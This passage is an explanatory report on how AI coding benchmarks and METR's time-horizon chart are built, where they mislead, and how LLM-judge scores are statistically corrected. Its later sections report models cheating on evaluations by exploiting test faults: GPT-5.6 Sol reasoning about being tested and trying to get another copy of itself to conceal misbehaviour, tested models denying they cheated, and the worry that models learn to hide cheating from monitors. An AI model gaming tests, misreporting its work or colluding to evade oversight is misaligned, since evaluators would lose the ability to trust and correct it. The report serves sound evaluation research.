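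Datacurve had a competing product to promote, but OpenAI's own audit of the 731 public problems was also unfavourable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter, which flagged 286 problems. Five engineers reviewed each of these, and by their labels 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the public set. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Neither review covered problems that the filter missed.

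The engineers named loose tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the public problems. About another quarter had faults that could make a correct patch fail, such as strict tests or misleading instructions. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To score that high, a model must satisfy some unstated requirements. It could guess them from the surrounding code, or it could have memorized or found the original fix. OpenAI had found in February that models had memorized less of SWE-Bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified, and that none reproduced a complete fix from memory.

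OpenAI retracted its recommendation in July 2026. Ganhotra notes that AI companies had already added footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-Bench Pro scores but kept publishing the scores, and wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail.

### Grading what a maintainer would accept

Because a patch can pass its tests and still not be good enough to merge, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, wrote maintainers' standards into its scorer. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks built by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a rubric, and some of its criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A patch that fails one blocker scores zero, even if it meets criteria worth 90% of the weight.

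Several checks address faults in older benchmarks. A language model can adapt a test to the names used in the patch, so that the test isn't too narrow. In the price example, it could point the test of `strip_commas` at whatever function removes the commas. Agents must also write their own tests, which have to fail on the old code. Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass, and also submits a valid but unusual one to see if it fails.

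FrontierCode uses an LLM judge to grade code quality, which brings back some of the biases that tests avoid, and it also depends on maintainers' opinions. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print all the program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output was correct, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` could split the message. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and tidied it up later. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their projects had once merged.

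Lu and colleagues also claim that FrontierCode is more accurate than other benchmarks, but they describe the advantage inconsistently. They say in one place that its false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another that it has 81% fewer misclassifications, counting both false positives and false negatives, than other leading benchmarks.

Cognition soon revised the benchmark as FrontierCode 1.1, with changes to the rubrics, according to the show notes to Wilson's podcast *What I learned from cheating clankers* (2026). The new version also distinguishes ordinary internet use from looking up a solution, and gives zero to runs flagged for the latter (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Scores from the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 16% on the 100 hardest tasks in version 1.0, and its successor Kimi K3 scored 44.2% in version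 1.1, but some of that rise may come from the new rubrics.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores for the same eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0, which makes the effect of changing a benchmark easier to see.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
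| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The rankings disagree on four of the 28 pairs, for a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Three of those pairs involve SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which drops from third to sixth. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had led with the model's 50.0% score on version 1.1. A company that trains a model and writes the benchmark could easily tune one to the other, even by accident. But SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and it led Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions, so the extra training helped about as much on the new tasks.

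Version 2.0 spreads the models' scores further apart, which Cognition presents as an advantage. A wider spread is useful only if the criteria measure the right things, and some of the new criteria check for work that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, a patch may also have to fix the same bug in a neighbouring part. In SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI treated hidden requirements as a flaw when a solver could not reasonably infer them. Whether Cognition's criteria are fair depends on what a competent programmer would infer from the prompt and the code.

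### One benchmark, several set-ups

Even with sound tests, scores from different companies may not be comparable. An agent's score depends partly on its *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls its time limits and retries. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites a case in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

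Marie compared the DeepSWE scores that four companies published in the same week of September 2026:

| Model | Published DeepSWE score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 67.4% |

The companies had run these models under different conditions. Each tended to test its own model and take its competitors' scores from leaderboards or announcements, so the new model might have had a better harness or more time to reason. On another benchmark, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. A difference that large probably comes from the set-up or the version of the benchmark.

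DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, which adds further uncertainty. The choice of tasks alone gives a score of 70% a margin of error of about eight points either way, as large as the whole range in the table. Running every model on the same tasks makes comparisons between them more precise, but only if the set-ups match too.

A change in set-up can also look like model progress. Epoch AI, which uses 484 of the 500 problems, warns in *SWE-bench Verified* that its harness had a major upgrade in February 2026, so a jump in its scores then might not come from better models.

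Some differences in set-up break the rules. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that one team's agent contained encrypted solutions and another's had uploaded the test files. The organisers removed both from the leaderboard. The first team apologised publicly, and the second said the upload was an accident.

### What passing the tests establishes

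A patch that passes SWE-bench's tests has at least run, produced the expected results on the tested inputs and left the older tests passing, none of which an LLM judge's approval guarantees. The constant reply that got a high score on AlpacaEval would score zero on SWE-bench, because the fail-to-pass tests fail unless the code changes.

If the tests are sound, failing them is also evidence that a patch is bad. METR's maintainers found almost none of the failed patches they read worth merging, so a team could use tests to discard most bad patches and save its reviewers' time for the rest. Tests that are too narrow would also reject good patches, so someone should read a sample of the failures.

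Tests can also show large differences between models in the same set-up. In METR's sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63. The maintainers would also have merged more of the newer model's patches, so their decisions and the test results showed the same broad direction of progress. METR does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

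## A chart of progress over time: METR's time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so it can't by itself show how much models have improved over several years. In its best-known chart, METR converts pass rates into human working time, which puts old and new models on one scale. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. The chart plots leading models' time horizons against their release dates.

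METR introduced the chart in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and it soon became common in arguments about the future of AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast AI 2027, has called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the chart also helped build support for slowing AI development.

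### Timing people and testing models

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can grade the result. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

METR first hires professionals and times them on the tasks, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says they earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than everyone else. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of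 the tasks, METR has no usable human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

An AI agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = logistic(b × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task. The fit chooses h and b separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b describes how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

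horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

METR's estimate of h for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. With an illustrative slope of b = 0.6, the formula gives these horizons:

| Success rate | (1/p − 1)^(1/b) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.1 | 49 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 0.099 | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 0.00047 | 8 seconds |

For anyone who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five, its horizon is therefore about half an hour, although the headline figure is nearly five hours. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to the slope, and would be 72 minutes if b were 1.

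### What the horizon does not mean

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) lists the ways people misread METR's time horizon. The most common mistake is to think it measures how long an AI can work by itself. The hours refer to how long people take to do the tasks, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, also treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

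Readers also overestimate how precise the time horizon is. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

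The figure doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. When METR applied the same method elsewhere, horizons for maths were fairly similar, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Sometimes the method may not work at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a higher price ought to mean more hours of work, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why.

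The most damaging mistake is probably to conclude that a company can hand over any task shorter than the horizon to a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could delegate the first group, but the horizon doesn't show which tasks are in it. For some work, success rates below 98% are of little use because mistakes are expensive or difficult to spot. METR can't measure horizons at rates of 98% or more. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

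METR's human times also come from people new to the problem. Employees who know a codebase well would often be faster than the contractors, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

### The case for the slope

Kwa argues that the paper's main result was the rate of growth, which doesn't depend on any single model's horizon. Over the long run, horizons doubled every six to seven months. An error that changes all task times by the same factor doesn't affect this rate. If every task really took half the recorded time, horizons of one, two and four hours would become half an hour, one hour and two hours, which is still two doublings.

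The defence is weaker against errors that grow with task length. Suppose measured horizons rise from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes in 70 months, which is ten doublings at seven months each. If the shortest task times are correct and the longest are twice the true value, there were only nine doublings, and the doubling time rises slightly, to 7.8 months. But suppose the last four measured doublings took only 16 months, and the whole error arose during them. Those four doublings become three, and the doubling time for that period rises from four months to 5.3. An error that barely changes the long-run trend could therefore produce much of an apparent acceleration.

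The recent trend is faster than one doubling every seven months. Kwa writes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about four months on the enlarged set of tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate. Kwa relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks lack measured human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

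Extending the line into the future is riskier still. Moss fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### A fitting mistake, and a score that falls when the model improves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly included a *regularisation* term, a penalty that favoured small values of b and so made every curve a little too shallow. A very capable model passes most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

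The correction prompted Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, to test METR's other choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6. The model then had the longest horizon, about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

In one test, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This strictly improved its record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Removing them allows a steeper curve.

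Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When Barry used each version to predict results on families of tasks it had not been fitted to, the most accurate version had the same slope for every model.

The choice of tasks made a larger difference than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised those five. They reward optimisation, at which this model seems unusually good, so Barry suspects that the result is genuine and shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

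The same sensitivity makes the score easy to game. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which decided the horizons of leading models in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its model heavily on them would lengthen the model's horizon without a matching gain in other software work. It might do this without having METR's chart in mind.

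By May 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks for the chart. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Tasks from 2 to 30 minutes

The horizon is a meaningful measure of ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. Using METR's results for 26 AI systems, they estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks based on which systems solved it, and used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time.

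Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore barely harder for an AI system than one that takes a few minutes.

A small improvement can then produce a large jump in the horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 54% of two-minute tasks and 46% of half-hour tasks, and its success rate falls evenly between them on the log scale. Its 50% horizon is about 8 minutes. If it improves by three percentage points at every length, the horizon becomes about 21 minutes. If success instead fell by 40 points for every tenfold increase in length, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by only 19%. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

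Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did, by every measure they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the most capable models, the methods gave nearly the same estimates.

This criticism does not overturn the trend. The researchers also computed a general ability score for each system, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit), and more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons did. METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even if "minutes" and "hours" are only approximate labels. The labels matter most to people who extend the line to tasks lasting weeks or months, and there is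 no data on whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours. Horizons would shoot up after modest progress if difficulty flattened again there, and would stall if it rose steeply.

### Errors in the stopwatch

METR's fit also treats each task's human time as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if error has inflated its time. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction might reduce Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry stresses that it is very uncertain.

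Other errors make the horizons too short. METR counts only people's successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in two hours, but that most people fail after six, is recorded as a two-hour task. A November reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa had earlier defended leaving them out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

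ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is good support for Kwa's defence of the slope.

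ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test one remaining bias, that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones. Because this error would grow with task length, it could change the slope.

### Comparisons with work inside the laboratories

The most serious challenge to METR's chart comes from data on how AI companies use their own models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons that OpenAI and Google published for real internal work with horizons extrapolated from the chart. For the same models, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177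 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

Naam, not METR, produced the 26.7-hour figure, by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units. The figure is far above the 16 hours at which METR considers its measurements unreliable, and the 80% horizon changes most with the choice of curve. The ratios are therefore better evidence against confident extrapolation than against METR's published measurements.

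Differences in the tasks could also account for much of the gap. METR checks that its tasks are possible, while colleagues sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, or so vague that no answer would satisfy them. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and b = 0.6, receives requests of which one in six cannot be satisfied, whatever its length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model must succeed on 96% of the feasible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 29 minutes to about a minute and a half, a factor of 20, with no change in the model. Naam's article includes a reply to critics who raised the issue of impossible tasks.

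This explanation doesn't answer the critics' point, since real work includes vague and badly chosen requests. METR's own results point in the same direction as Naam's. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR graded the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. For example, maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that had passed the tests.

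Naam also says that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the gap between benchmark and workplace stayed constant, the doubling time would still hold for real work, but a widening gap would mean that the horizon doubles more slowly there. But four months is a short time, and staff who get a better model may start giving it harder requests, which would hold its success rate down.

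The comparison covers two companies, and Anthropic has released less detailed data than the other. Naam criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the strongest evidence from a study of Anthropic's internal work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the study claims that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

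### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has to decide what counts as a success. This is easy for most models, but for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using methods the task rules out, instead of solving the task as intended.

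| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose the model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four cheating runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR would like to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had always worked honestly.

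Counting the four runs as failures is correct only if the model would have failed all of them without cheating. If it could have solved some of the tasks but cheated anyway, perhaps because cheating was quicker, the estimate is too low. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do, so the estimate is too high unless it could have solved every one. The figure of 270 hours is also about nine times the length of the longest task in the set, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

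Leaving the runs out assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded on them at the same rate as on the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the missing runs would have been failures, and the estimate is too high. If it cheats mainly on tasks it could have solved honestly, the estimate is too low. In this evaluation, leaving the runs out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

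How to score a run that only fools the tests depends on what is being measured. A customer who wants a working program gets nothing from such a run, so for the customer it is a failure and 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures. Someone assessing danger wants to know what the model could do if it tried, and 11.3 hours may understate that.

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-run trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of that review, and asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

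### When detected cheating falls

GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a common problem. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of a task can both affect how often a model cheats, so rates from different evaluators are hard to compare.

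By December 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). If their behaviour has really changed, the models are more useful and their scores are easier to trust.

METR had warned in advance against taking such a result at face value. It found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, since they suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR had some basis for this concern, since GPT-5.6 Sol had reasoned about the evaluation it was in, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

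An evaluator can count only the cheating it detects. Suppose an older model cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs and the evaluator catches half of them, so the reported rate is 10%. A newer model, also tested on 1,000 runs, has a reported rate of 2%. It may have cheated in 40 runs, with half of them caught as before, or in 200 runs, hiding the signs so well that the evaluator caught only one in ten.

Hidden cheating would also distort the time horizon. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find suspicious runs, and it scores any cheating they miss as a success. If GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden all its cheating, METR's standard method would have produced the figure above 270 hours, with no sign that anything was wrong.

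Honest improvement is a plausible explanation when developers have been trying to reduce cheating, and the warning does not show that the newer models are hiding anything. To distinguish honest improvement from hidden cheating, an evaluator could add tasks with no honest solution, so that any pass is a sign of cheating even if no one can see how it happened. A model that recognises such a test could still behave well during it and cheat elsewhere. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot settle the question, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems. It also praises OpenAI for not penalising the model's written reasoning during training, since such penalties could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

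### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that are more open-ended and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier set.

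Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still growing exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which matches the recent trend rather than the six to seven months that Kwa gives for the long run.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

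A program can check every task on METR's original chart, so the tasks resemble the problems on which companies train their models. Kwa had pointed out that any automatically graded task can also be used for training, which makes it hard to build a benchmark of such tasks that doesn't overstate performance in real work. A doubling time measured on these tasks may not apply at all to work that requires judgement.

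The new results on judgement are also harder to interpret because they depend on people's opinions. METR's study of code patches allowed for this by having the maintainers judge human patches too. The verdict on the AI-designed evaluations would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals the same staff would call useful. If they would accept one human proposal in ten, then ten AI proposals of the same quality would all be rejected by chance about a third of the time. If they would accept half, that would happen about once in a thousand times. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread gradually like other technologies, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said that a fuller understanding will take much more work.

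## How a scorer is checked and corrected with human labels

Human labels on a sample of outputs give a scorer's error rates, which an evaluator can use to try to correct the scores of outputs that nobody has read.

### The labelled sample

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for teams that build AI products, recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure that an LLM judge has to detect. The team can put 10% to 20% of them in the judge's prompt, use another 40% to 45% while refining the prompt, and keep the rest for one final test. Without that separate test, the team would pick whichever prompt agreed best with these particular labels, and part of the agreement would be luck.

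The guide suggests including 30 to 50 failures in the final test if possible. Even then, if a judge catches 80% of 40 failures, that estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. A random sample seldom contains that many failures. If 2% of replies break a rule, 200 random replies will include about four violations. Reviewing only the replies the scorer flagged is quicker but can't reveal violations the scorer missed.

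### Agreement when violations are rare

Suppose people and a scorer label the same 1,000 replies:

| | People: violation | People: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: flagged | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Scorer: cleared | 15 | 957 | 972 |
| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

The scorer agrees with people on 960 replies, or 96%, but it finds only 3 of the 18 violations. A scorer that cleared every reply would agree with people on 98.2%.

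Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each flagged items at random at its usual rate. Here it is 1.8% × 2.8% + 98.2% × 97.2%, or 95.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.955)/(1 − 0.955), or 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

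Kappa also depends on how common violations are. A scorer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a kappa of 0.53 when 10% of replies are violations, but only 0.12 when 1% are. The kappa on one set of conversations is therefore a poor guide to the kappa on another, so evaluators should report sensitivity and specificity as well.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

A scorer's flags consist of real violations that it caught and compliant replies that it flagged by mistake:

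flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who wanted to use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

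The LLM judge in DriftBench had a sensitivity of 16.7% and a specificity of 97.5% on whole proposals. If a judge with this sensitivity and specificity flags 6.4% of proposals, the estimated true rate is (0.064 + 0.975 − 1) / (0.167 + 0.975 − 1) = 0.039/0.142, or about 27%, which is more than four times the flagged rate.

Dividing by a number as small as 0.142 multiplies any error in the top of the fraction by seven. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the two rates themselves:

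| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate when 6.4% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 97.5% | 27% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 52% |
| 30% | 97.5% | 14% |
| 16.7% | 96% | 19% |
| 16.7% | 99% | 34% |
| 80% | 97.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 4.5% |

An error of about ten percentage points in a scorer's estimated sensitivity hardly changes the corrected rate if the scorer catches most violations, but it can double or halve the rate if the scorer misses most of them. The formula can also give a negative rate. If the judge flagged only 2% of proposals, fewer than its expected false alarms, the estimate would be −3.5%.

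*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. DriftBench's rates come from 30 proposals with a violation and 79 without. With so few labels, the 95% interval around the estimate runs from 0 to about 46%. Narrowing it would require more human labels or a better judge; grading more proposals with the same judge would not help. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each type, then using the rest of the labeling budget on whichever type contributes more uncertainty.

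### Different error rates for different systems

Labelling is expensive, so evaluators often want to reuse the same error rates for every system they compare. Suppose systems A and B both break a rule in 10% of replies. The scorer's specificity is 95% for both, but it catches 80% of A's violations and only 40% of B's, perhaps because B phrases them more smoothly. The scorer therefore flags 12.5% of A's replies and 8.5% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both figures using the average sensitivity of 60%, the estimates become 13.6% for A and 6.4% for B, which widens the false gap between the systems from 4 percentage points to 7.3.

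*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. Two LLM judges graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
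| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges' raw scores favoured the wrong model. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake two or three times larger, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

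In biology, measuring the judges' error rates separately for each model would have given a clear warning against using a shared correction. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and the judges' measured error rates looked similar enough for both to share a correction. That correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

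*Prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses human labels to correct an estimate based on the scorer. Suppose people find violations in 12% of a sample of 200 replies, and the scorer flags 9% of the same replies. On 10,000 other replies, the scorer flags 11%. Its rate was 3 percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the larger set is 11% plus 3 points, or 14%.

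The version that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, adds a weight:

estimate = human rate on the sample + weight × (scorer's rate on the large set − scorer's rate on the sample)

With a weight of 1, this gives the same 14%. PPI++ sets the weight to keep the estimate's variance low. If the scorer is hardly better than guessing, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the human labels, so a bad scorer can't push the estimate to an extreme value the way it can with the other correction. PPI++ was the only method in the table that picked the right model in biology, though it estimated the lead at about three times its real size.

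Correcting a scorer requires representative human labels for every system in the comparison. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered methods can become biased when the labelled sample differs from the replies under test, for example because violations have become more common since the sample was labelled. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle a change in how common violations are, as long as the scorer's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that it is risky to assume the same error rates across models, so an evaluator comparing two systems should usually collect human labels for both.

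### Getting more from a few labels

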